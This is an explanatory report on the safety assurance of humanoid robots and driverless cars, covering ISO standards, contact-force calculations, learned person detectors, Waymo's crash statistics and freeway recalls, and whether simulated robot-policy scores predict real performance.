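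At level d, the safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and at level e, less than one per ten million. Even if Digit had no dangerous failures in its 65,000 hours, we could conclude only that the rate was below one in about 21,700 hours, using the same rule as for Figure 03's 200-hour run. Demonstrating level d from field experience would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or almost three years for a fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day.

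Engineers therefore calculate the reliability of most safety functions from the failure rates of the parts, the backup channels and the share of faults that self-tests detect. For example, a sensor might fail dangerously four times in ten million hours, the safety controller once, and the switches that cut the motor power three times. Together they would fail dangerously eight times in that period, which meets level d.

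The switches alone cannot make a legged robot safe, because the leg motors, battery, balance sensors and balancing software must also work until the robot is seated. If these together failed once in 10,000 hours, the safety function's failure rate would be 100 times the maximum allowed for level d, however good its detector was.

Two kinds of safety function let people and robots work without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. Neuromeka's unfenced soldering robot works this way, and the table above applies the same principle to a walking robot. An arm does not need time to sit down or room to fall, so the usual calculation for an arm includes neither.

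The other kind limits the force of a contact. ISO's technical specification 15066 gives limits for different parts of the body. For an adult's chest, the limit is 140 newtons for steady pressure and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The specification also gives a simple formula for a collision with a person who is free to move backwards:

F = v √(μk)

Here F is the peak force, v the speed at which the robot and the person meet, and k the stiffness of the body part, which is 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest. The term μ combines the two moving masses:

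μ = (m₁ × m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

The specification uses 40 kg for the person's upper body. With 129 kg for Digit 5, the reduced mass μ is about 30.5 kg. To keep the force below 280 newtons, the robot could then move no faster than 0.32 metres per second, much slower than a normal walk. At 1.5 metres per second, the force would be about 1,300 newtons. The formula assumes a hard robot, so padding would lower the force.

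The early Digit, at 45 kg, could have moved at 0.38 metres per second, so its much lower weight makes little difference in a standing collision, but weight matters far more in a fall. If Digit 5 rested its full weight on somebody's chest, it would press with about 1,265 newtons, nine times the limit for steady pressure. Limiting the motors' force would not help, because the force comes from gravity.

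### The standards for arms and for balancing robots

In 2025, ISO published the first new edition since 2011 of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it, and Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings. The division matters because an arm that is safe on its own can become dangerous when fitted with a blade. The new edition includes the guidance on contact limits and separation previously published in ISO/TS 15066, and gives more detailed requirements for safety functions.

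It also adds requirements for cybersecurity. A safety function gives little protection if an attacker can switch it off, even if its parts rarely fail. Shelton told the Senate that security researchers had found that attackers could take over one Chinese humanoid remotely.

ISO 10218 assumes that a robot can be stopped by cutting its power, and the equivalent standard for balancing robots, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they move on legs, wheels or by other means. The standard will therefore apply to two-wheeled balancing machines as well as humanoids.

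The scope is narrower than the name "humanoid safety standard" would suggest:

- It covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Homes, shops and hospital wards are outside it.
- It leaves out robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control, and robots that people ride or wear.
- It does not deal with the special hazards of extreme climates, explosive atmospheres or dangerous loads such as molten metal.
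- It concerns the robot itself. A second part, which ISO plans to develop separately, will cover how to integrate the robot into a workplace.

In June 2026, the draft was at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had sent it to the responsible committee for comment. ISO listed no publication date. The draft still has to go through a wider ballot and usually a final one, so publication before the middle of 2027 looks unlikely. Agility may well deliver the first Digit 5 robots before the standard is published. It would then have to use general machinery standards and its own risk assessment to argue that the robots are safe.

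Agility is helping to write the draft and a related US technical report. The company argues, correctly, that shared standards are better than each company's private rules because they draw on more people's experience. Few people outside Agility know as much about falling humanoids, but it also has a product to certify and therefore an interest in what the tests require. That is a good reason for customers and unions to take part as well.

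### Can a learned person detector be a safety function?

Factories have used safety laser scanners for decades. A typical scanner sweeps a horizontal plane near the floor and stops the machine if anything enters a set area. It doesn't have to identify the object, which makes it simple to test.

On a humanoid, the scanner's sensing plane tilts and bobs with every step. The scanner can also miss an arm that reaches over a table. Because it cannot tell a person from a pallet, it either stops the robot constantly or ignores expected objects. Frequent false stops also tempt people to switch the scanner off.

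A neural network that recognises people in camera images can avoid much of this. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer that runs Digit 5's person detection, argues for using one in a safety function. The computer's main chip includes a safety section with its own power and clock, physically isolated from the part that runs the neural networks. A design for cameras mounted around a building includes a monitor that checks for blocked lenses, lost connections and images unlike the training data. When it finds one of these problems, the system stops relying on the network and returns to a safer state. The software also discards reports that arrive too late.

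These measures deal well with a hardware fault or a covered camera, but a network can also fail when every part works. It may fail to detect someone who is crouching, half hidden or wearing a colour that blends into the shelves, and the safety section will then act on the wrong output. The monitor helps only if it flags the image as unusual. NVIDIA's design accepts an event only above a high confidence threshold, which reduces false stops but can make missed people more likely.

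The required accuracy is hard to reach and even harder to prove. Suppose a Digit meets people ten times an hour. A detector that recognises them in 99.99% of encounters would miss somebody about once every 1,000 hours. To stay below one miss in a million hours, it could miss no more than one encounter in ten million. Showing this would take about 30 million encounters without a miss. The network gets many pictures of each encounter, but these are not independent chances to detect the person, because someone half hidden in one frame is probably half hidden in the next.

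Simulation can generate encounters between robots and people at little expense, and NVIDIA's design uses synthetic camera images for testing. But simulated people are simplified, and simulations omit the cases nobody anticipated, which matter most.

A robot with two detectors can rely less on each one. If a learned detector misses one encounter in 10,000 and a different kind of sensor misses one in 1,000, both will miss the same encounter only once in ten million, provided that their errors are independent. They would not be independent if a rack hid the person from both. Even so, the most convincing role for a learned detector at present is to make the robot slow down early, while a simpler sensor can still stop it at close range.

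Letting a learned detector switch off another safeguard is much riskier. NVIDIA describes an automated forklift whose own safety sensors mistake trailer walls for obstacles. When outside cameras detect no workers in the loading area, the system mutes those sensors so that the forklift can work at full speed. It reactivates them when a person enters or a camera's view deteriorates. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the concept. But if the cameras fail to detect a worker, the forklift's own safety sensors stay muted while that person is in the loading area.

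Agility Robotics accepts that it needs separate evidence for the detector. It wants to measure how well AI models perform in safety tasks, identify the causes of their failures and keep monitoring them after delivery, in case conditions change. NVIDIA's inspection laboratory is examining Digit's safety software before an outside body decides on certification. The laboratory is independently accredited, although NVIDIA also sells the computer in the robot. Publishing the detector's miss rate by posture, clothing, lighting and distance after the certification decision would let customers judge the detector for themselves.

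### A death in a robot cell

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old US worker went into a robot cell to adjust a sensor. The worker then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check that the problem was gone. The worker watched three robots complete two cycles, then entered one robot's station during the third cycle. The robot's arm moved down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

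This account comes from The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. Its only source is OSHA's accident record 104653.015. The account mentions no malfunction, and the arm may have repeated the movement it had made twice before. If so, a more reliable robot would not have prevented the death.

A person reached a robot that was running automatically, so the safeguards failed to keep the two apart. An interlocked gate should stop the robots when somebody opens it, but the interlock could not help if the worker stayed inside after the gate closed. In that case, the restart procedure should have required the operator to check that the cell was empty. For tests that somebody must watch from inside, ISO 10218 provides a manual mode, in which the arm moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second and only while a person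 holds down an enabling switch. The account does not show whether the cell lacked these measures or somebody bypassed them.

A person detector on the robot might have saved the worker, if it was active. But technicians tend to disable sensors during maintenance, and the job in this case was to adjust one. A technician who repairs Digit 5's person detector will face a similar problem, because checking the repair means walking up to a robot that may not detect people. Agility would be wise to require a barrier or a support frame for that test, even at sites where Digit normally works without one.

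### A kick at a show

In June 2026, a Unitree G1, the model that Shehata taught to dance, kicked a child at a show. The robot may have malfunctioned, or it may have worked as programmed. Shehata's dance policy, for example, senses only the robot's own body, so the robot would make the same leg movement whether or not the space in front of it was empty.

The child was within reach of the robot's leg, and no safeguard stopped the leg in time. The cause of the kick is harder to identify than the missing safety measure, a rope or low fence far enough away to prevent it without any change to the robot. The G1 is about 1.3 m tall, so a distance that protects people if it falls would be more than enough to protect them from a kick. Organisers would also need to allow for drift, since Shehata's robot finished its longest dance about 1.5 m from where it had started.

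The show would not have been covered by the draft standard for balancing robots, which applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. The force limits in specification 15066 would not have helped either, because they are for adult workers. Agility Robotics argues that when a robot strikes a bystander at a demonstration, the robot's maker has not made safety a priority. That may be fair to some manufacturers, but Agility competes with them. The people who run a show also affect its safety, because they decide how close a child can stand.

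## Waymo's crash record and its freeway closures

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis among the public, with no fence around them. Waymo's *Safety Impact* data hub reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. At an average of 20 miles an hour, this would be about 13.6 million hours, some 200 times the runtime that Agility reports for all its Digit robots. But in November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

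### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, requires companies to report crashes of their driverless cars, including minor ones. Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the number of crashes in these reports by the miles its cars drove without a human driver. For the human benchmark, it divides the number of vehicles in police crash records by state estimates of the miles people drove. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same counties as Waymo's cars and leaves out freeways.

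Waymo then adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles in the centre, the right benchmark is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five per million miles. Without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would look worse than they are because they drive on busier streets.

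For crashes with any reported injury, the rates Waymo gives for its five cities imply 183 crashes:

183 / 271.3 = 0.67 crashes per million miles

At the human benchmark of 3.77, human drivers would have had about 1,023 crashes (271.3 × 3.77). The reduction is therefore 1 − 183/1,023, or 82%.

The count of 183 depends partly on luck. Waymo models crashes with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 157 to 212 for the count, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. The table applies the same calculation to two other outcomes. The calculation treats the human rates as exact, since they come from billions of miles of driving.

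| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,023 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only three crashes. It could also change as records arrive, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it.

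The reduction in injury crashes is 90% in San Francisco but 65% in Los Angeles. Most of the difference comes from the human benchmarks, which are 6.71 and 2.49 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but 54% of the expected human crashes, so an error in its benchmark would substantially affect the overall reduction. If that benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the correct figure would be about 75%.

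The largest reduction was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction in front-to-rear crashes was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's total. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car waiting at a red light can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

### The study of 56.7 million miles

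*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, applied the same basic method to 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes than human drivers in several of the 11 crash types studied, including those involving cyclists, motorcyclists and pedestrians. All three broad outcomes in the table above were also significantly less frequent than with human drivers.

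The study found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The reduction is still 96% after 271.3 million miles, but the interval has narrowed to about 94% to 98%. The study also found 91% fewer intersection crashes in which an airbag deployed, with an interval of 76% to 98%.

None of the 11 crash types showed a statistically significant increase, but some are too rare for a moderate increase to be distinguished from chance. The results are most convincing for common crashes and large differences.

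### Why deaths need far more miles

Waymo has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, so it publishes only a comparison that combines them with serious injuries. *Safety Impact* pools years of driving but has only three crashes in that combined category.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and Waymo's cars have half as many. Waymo would need to drive roughly 1.6 billion miles to show the difference with 95% confidence. Over that distance, human drivers would have 16 fatal crashes and Waymo's cars would have about eight. The 95% interval for a count of eight runs from 3.5 to 15.8, which just excludes 16. Human drivers would have 16 injury crashes in only 4.2 million miles.

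Waymo says in *From the road* (2026) that it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it would have enough data on injury crashes in about a week, but enough on deaths only after nearly eight years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that a larger difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate would take less time to detect. But even with no fatal crashes, Waymo would have to drive about 300 million miles to show that its rate was below the assumed human rate, under the rule used earlier for Figure 03's 200-hour run.

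### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's cars are compared with the average human driver, which is a low standard because the benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety features. Waymo says it wants to measure how its cars affect roads as they are now, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a reasonable answer for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a different comparison.

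There is some evidence from comparisons with stricter benchmarks than the average human driver. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found that over 25 million miles Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, but it had only about one million driverless miles from Waymo.

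People also often don't report crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human benchmark for injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. If San Francisco's benchmark were also twice as high as it should be, the reduction would be 64%. The national estimate may be wrong for particular cities, but it would have to be very wrong to remove the difference between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmark for airbag crashes, and the reduction there is also 82%.

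The airbag figure also shows that empty trips cannot explain the whole difference in injuries. A taxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to be injured, whereas an ordinary car always has a driver, but Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. US police recorded 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022.

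Waymo leaves out crashes that a driverless car causes without touching anyone, for example by braking suddenly, because police records do not count vehicles that make no contact. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it could still favour Waymo if driverless cars cause more of these crashes than people do.

Finally, Waymo is assessing its own product, though independent researchers can check much of the work because Waymo publishes its data and NHTSA holds the crash reports. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, also found that Waymo's crash rate was falling, even though its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. However, the mileage used to calculate crash rates comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids using that mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types. Its results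 are in the same direction as Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

On balance, the evidence for a large reduction in injury crashes on city streets is strong. The size of the reduction is less certain than the 79% to 85% interval suggests, because the interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the benchmark.

### Testing and staged release

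Crash records become available only after the cars are on the road. Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against a set of criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to operate.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and placed its own car in them. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's 2020 paper also includes simulated collisions in its record of safety performance.

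The Chandler results are good evidence that the software avoids many mistakes people make. But a test set built from human crashes is unlikely to reveal mistakes that only software makes, such as several cars in a row driving between the same cones. On a closed course, engineers can test the real sensors with real cones, signs and police cars, but they still have to think of the layout first. Neither version of the June recall filing mentions simulation or closed-course tests of the fix.

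Staged release is meant to catch problems that these tests miss. A company starts with a person at the wheel, then removes the person, and gradually extends the operating domain, the places and conditions in which the car may drive. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service with light vehicles. The department also requires a safety case.

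Waymo's present fleet covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. Human drivers would have only 0.19 injury crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate, so 50,000 test miles can reveal obvious faults but are too few to establish a crash rate. Once a service is running, the DMV can limit its fleet size, speed, locations or weather conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) reviews passenger safety separately. A letter from the CPUC (2026) concerns Waymo's updated safety plan for an expansion that the DMV had already approved.

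Limiting where driverless cars operate can itself cause problems. In April 2024, Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. One driverless car came to a closed road in San Francisco and pulled over behind the cones because its only other route was the freeway. Five more Waymo cars and several human drivers followed it, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024). Waymo's roadside team took up to half an hour to clear the lanes.

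### From the freeway launch to the first recall

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025. According to Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, Waymo engineering director Pierre Kreitmann noted at the time that collisions are more severe on freeways and that construction and police activity can look different there. A car at 65 miles an hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25.

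The first closed-lane incidents in Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), happened in Phoenix. One car drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company improved how it identified and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of that month's incidents, describes seeing construction signs, flashing lights and police in the distance, and then feeling the car speed up.

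Waymo's safety board decided on 8 June to recall all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. A software recall does not necessarily take a car off the road, because Waymo can update its fleet remotely. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already installed a fix.

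The filing describes two possible faults. The software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding another freeway hazard and enter the zone to get away from it. The original version, which NHTSA dates to 17 June, promised software improvements without much detail. By the amended version of 2 July, Waymo had made several changes:

- The software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards.
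- A car slowed down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, and responded better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that entered one.

Waymo started installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. News reports date the return to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July for Phoenix. The July dates may refer to the return of public rides. The filing gives the start of any freeway operation and is the better source for when cars went back.

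### Closed lanes again

Waymo added freeway rides in Austin in September. Its cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents.

The DMV focused on two events. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, attributes both dates to a DMV spokesperson.

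The entries by three cars at Burlingame were probably separate from the three incidents on 9 November. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) also dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, which would place them among the first eight incidents. However, the published accounts do not give the location of the 9 November incidents, so both descriptions could refer to the same three cars, with one date wrong. In either case, the entries on 18 May were an earlier event.

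On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order lasts until the company shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, but continued testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. The public learned of the order on 17 November.

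Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in which something briefly blocked a Waymo's view of a police officer after the car had obeyed the officer's signal. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

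### Why the first fix did not hold

Waymo attributes the later closed-lane incidents to unusual circumstances, and at the end of November it was still working on a permanent remedy. It has not said publicly which part of the June fix failed.

The June recall concerned construction zones, while the November recall concerns closed freeway lanes more generally. Software that depends on recognising construction could miss a closed lane that looks normal apart from a few cones. Waymo's better information about planned closures would not help if a crew started early, moved the closure or did not appear in the data. The new priorities could also have worked in most layouts but failed in others. Waymo has not confirmed any of these plausible explanations.

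A summer with no incidents in the recall count may have made the fix look more effective than it was. The filing lists incidents on three dates in the 187 days of freeway service before the first recall, or about one every 62 days. Cars returned on 25 June, and the next counted incidents came no earlier than 1 October, 98 days later. If incident dates had continued at the same rate, there would still have been about a 21% chance of going 98 days without one. This is a rough estimate, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the fleet was growing.

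The number of dates on which cars entered closures is more informative than the number of cars. The cars run the same software, so when one misreads a set of cones, the next is likely to misread it too. Seven cars entering the same kind of closure on the same day are therefore not seven independent tests. Potter reports that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They are rare among more than half a million rides a week, but the clusters in April and May suggest a repeatable fault.

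These incidents are also hard to find in testing because they are rare. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have given about 2.9 million rides between 1 October and 9 November, or roughly 260,000 rides for each closed-lane incident. Most of those rides probably stayed on city streets, so the rate per freeway ride was higher. Even so, a few thousand test trips could easily have passed without an incident.

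A software fix may also have fallen short in Waymo's handling of school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo's December 2025 recall of cars that stopped for school buses and then moved off while the buses still had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. In November 2026, the agency began investigating whether the fix had failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix.

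### How both records can be true

The crash comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. *Safety Impact* does not make entirely clear whether the 271.3 million miles include some freeway driving. If they do, the comparison would slightly favor Waymo, because freeways generally have fewer crashes per mile. Either way, the 82% reduction does not show that the cars are safe on freeways.

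The two records also cover different events. Waymo reported no collisions from the 11 autumn incidents, so they would not have raised its crash rate even if the data had extended beyond June. The crash rate treats miles as crash-free even if the car speeds past a road worker and misses by a metre. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking, system failures and cars that get stuck, which may help regulators notice problems before a crash. However, a car can drive through a closed lane without any of these happening.

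Even a death in a construction zone might barely change the crash comparison. One more serious crash would raise Waymo's count from three to four and lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore stay excellent while the cars handle one rare situation badly. The incidents do not prove that Waymo is worse than people at avoiding closed lanes, because human drivers enter them too and Waymo's data don't show how often.

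*Safety Impact* averages years of driving across many software versions, which makes its results harder to interpret. Waymo replies that recent versions carry more weight because the fleet now drives more, and that dividing the data would make the results less certain. Both points are correct, but a passenger rides with the current version, and a new release could improve safety in one situation while reducing it in another.

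Comparing the data hub with an older edition gives a partial check on the newer releases. Through December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities and had about 122 injury crashes. In the next six months, its cars drove another 92 million miles in those cities and had about 54 more. The rate fell from 0.71 to 0.59 injury crashes per million miles. The fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the newer releases made injury crashes more common on city streets. The check is too coarse to detect a fault that appears only at a few closures.

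Restricting the operating domain is a sensible response to this kind of evidence. Waymo did this earlier in 2026 after its cars drove into floodwater. On faster roads, the cars could slow down for a flooded lane without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). California's order likewise removes the freeway hazard without waiting for engineers to find its cause. It also keeps the cars on city streets, where banning them would probably cause more injuries if people drove those miles instead.

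## Laboratory tests of whether simulated scores predict real performance

Waymo could compare its cars with human drivers because its cars had driven hundreds of millions of miles. A robotics laboratory may have time for only ten real trials of each task, so researchers would like to replace most real trials with simulated ones. Whether this works depends on how well a policy's score in simulation predicts its score on hardware.

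### RoboDojo's two rankings

In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose policies for two-armed robots on 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, such as stacking bowls, hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. They ran 30 policies in simulation, mostly for 150 trials per task, and ten of these on hardware, for ten trials per task. They measured each policy's success rate and also gave it a score out of 100, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Three people scored every video of the hardware trials without knowing which policy it showed.

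People who operated the arms remotely did far better than any policy. In simulation they succeeded in 76.0% of trials, compared with 8.8% for the best policy. On hardware they succeeded in every trial, while the best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8%. The operators had helped record the training demonstrations and knew the tasks well, but their results show that the arms can do the tasks.

The table compares the ten policies that took both tests, with their ranks among the ten in brackets.

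| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Real successes in 180 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 (1) | 22.9 (1) | 23 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 (2) | 7.6 (5) | 6 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 (3) | 7.9 (4) | 7 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 (4) | 4.1 (8) | 3 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 (5) | 9.0 (3) | 8 |
| π0 | 3.5 (6) | 5.8 (7) | 3 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 (7) | 5.9 (6) | 3 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 (8) | 12.0 (2) | 13 |
| DM0 | 0.5 (9) | 0.0 (10) | 0 |
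| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 (10) | 1.6 (9) | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Between the simulation and hardware rankings of these ten policies, it is 0.58, but with so few policies the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9. InternVLA-A1 has the largest gap between its two ranks, eighth in simulation and second on hardware. Eleven of its 13 successes on hardware came from two tasks, stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Without this policy, the correlation rises to 0.77.

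This disagreement is weaker evidence against simulators than it looks, because the simulated and real tasks are not matched one to one. A policy that is good with bowls, for example, scores higher on a real test that includes them. Chen and colleagues also trained each model separately for simulation and for each of the three real robots, so the two rankings compare model designs rather than the same trained policies. The choice of robot doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. All the simulated tasks use one type of arm, and counting only the real results from that arm lowers the correlation to 0.50.

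Policy rankings can also change within the simulator. When Chen and colleagues varied the background, lighting, clutter and objects, the policy that scored highest in standard scenes dropped to seventh place, and its score fell from 22.0 points to 1.6.

### Unstable and unsafe motion

On the real robots, several policies jittered, swung back and forth, or repeated a movement without making progress. DM0 often sent such erratic commands that staff had to watch it closely or step in. The evaluators could stop a trial if the robot was likely to damage itself or its surroundings, for example by hitting the table.

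Some policies jittered in simulation too, where it could only lower their scores, but on hardware the same motion can break a gripper or injure someone. Neither the success rate nor the score distinguishes harmless failures from dangerous ones. DM0 scored zero on all 18 real tasks, the same score a robot that never moved would get. Judging whether a policy is safe to run requires a separate count of collisions and manual stops.

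### What ten or twenty trials can show

A perfect record gives only an upper limit on the failure rate, as with Figure 03's handovers. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the one-sided 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A robot that passed all 20 trials could still need help about once every seven jobs.

Results near 50% are even less certain. With five successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 50% plus or minus 31 percentage points. RoboDojo's real tasks produced many zeros, but each one is weak evidence, since a policy that succeeds 26% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all ten trials. Pooling the tasks narrows the interval. π0.5 succeeded in 23 of 180 trials, so its interval is about 9% to 18% if the trials are independent and equally hard.

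A laboratory needs nearly 400 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time. RoboDojo's 180 real trials of π0.5 took 202 minutes. At that rate, both sets of trials would take around 15 hours.

Automation can reduce the labour of testing. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a real robot station that evaluates each result and resets the scene without a person. Its developers estimate that 19 hours of testing required three minutes of human work. The tests still occupy a robot for all 19 hours, and the station can test only tasks whose scenes it can reset.

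### Studies that find close agreement

Other researchers have found much closer agreement than RoboDojo did, often with a video world model. This neural network generates the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's action, so it needs no physics equations. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies inside a video world model, starting each run from the first images of a real trial. The policy chose an action, the model generated the resulting images, and the policy used those to choose its next action. After 30 simulated seconds, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the video from 0 to 5.

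The study compared its simulated scores with those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real trials from several laboratories. Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, was 0.989. Even with only eight policies, its 95% interval is about 0.94 to 0.998. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.970. The 4,186 videos took a total of 100 hours on one graphics processor.

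*WorldComposer* (2026) instead describes generated simulation scenes that resemble real ones. *ProWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) both use world models.

| Study | What it compared | Pearson's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues | 8 policies | 0.989 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 pairs of a policy and a task | 0.95 |
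| *WorldComposer* | 4 policies on 3 tasks, at several levels of difficulty | 0.91 |

The difference from RoboDojo is at least partly due to how closely Jeon and colleagues matched their simulated trials to the real ones. They used the same policies, instructions and starting images, and trained their world model on recordings from the same kind of robot. The correlation also rose as they added trials, because random errors averaged out.

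The scoring method also matters. When GPT-4o marked each video only as a success or a failure, the rank correlation fell from 0.970 to 0.922. When it also used the often distorted wrist camera view to judge success, the correlation fell to 0.862. Jeon and colleagues compared these methods on the same eight policies, so the best method's correlation may be slightly lower on new policies. Their scale also gives 3 points to a video in which the world model breaks down as the robot touches the object, but only 2 to one in which the robot approaches the object without touching it.

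*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* gave its world model an easier task than the result suggests. The model received the first image and the actions the policy had taken in the matching real session. Those actions already included the policy's reactions to the real scene, so the model only had to predict their results.

A good result from one world model also does not show that others predict real performance well. On the 12 pairs in *ProWorld*, an older world model called Ctrl-World reached a correlation of only 0.33.

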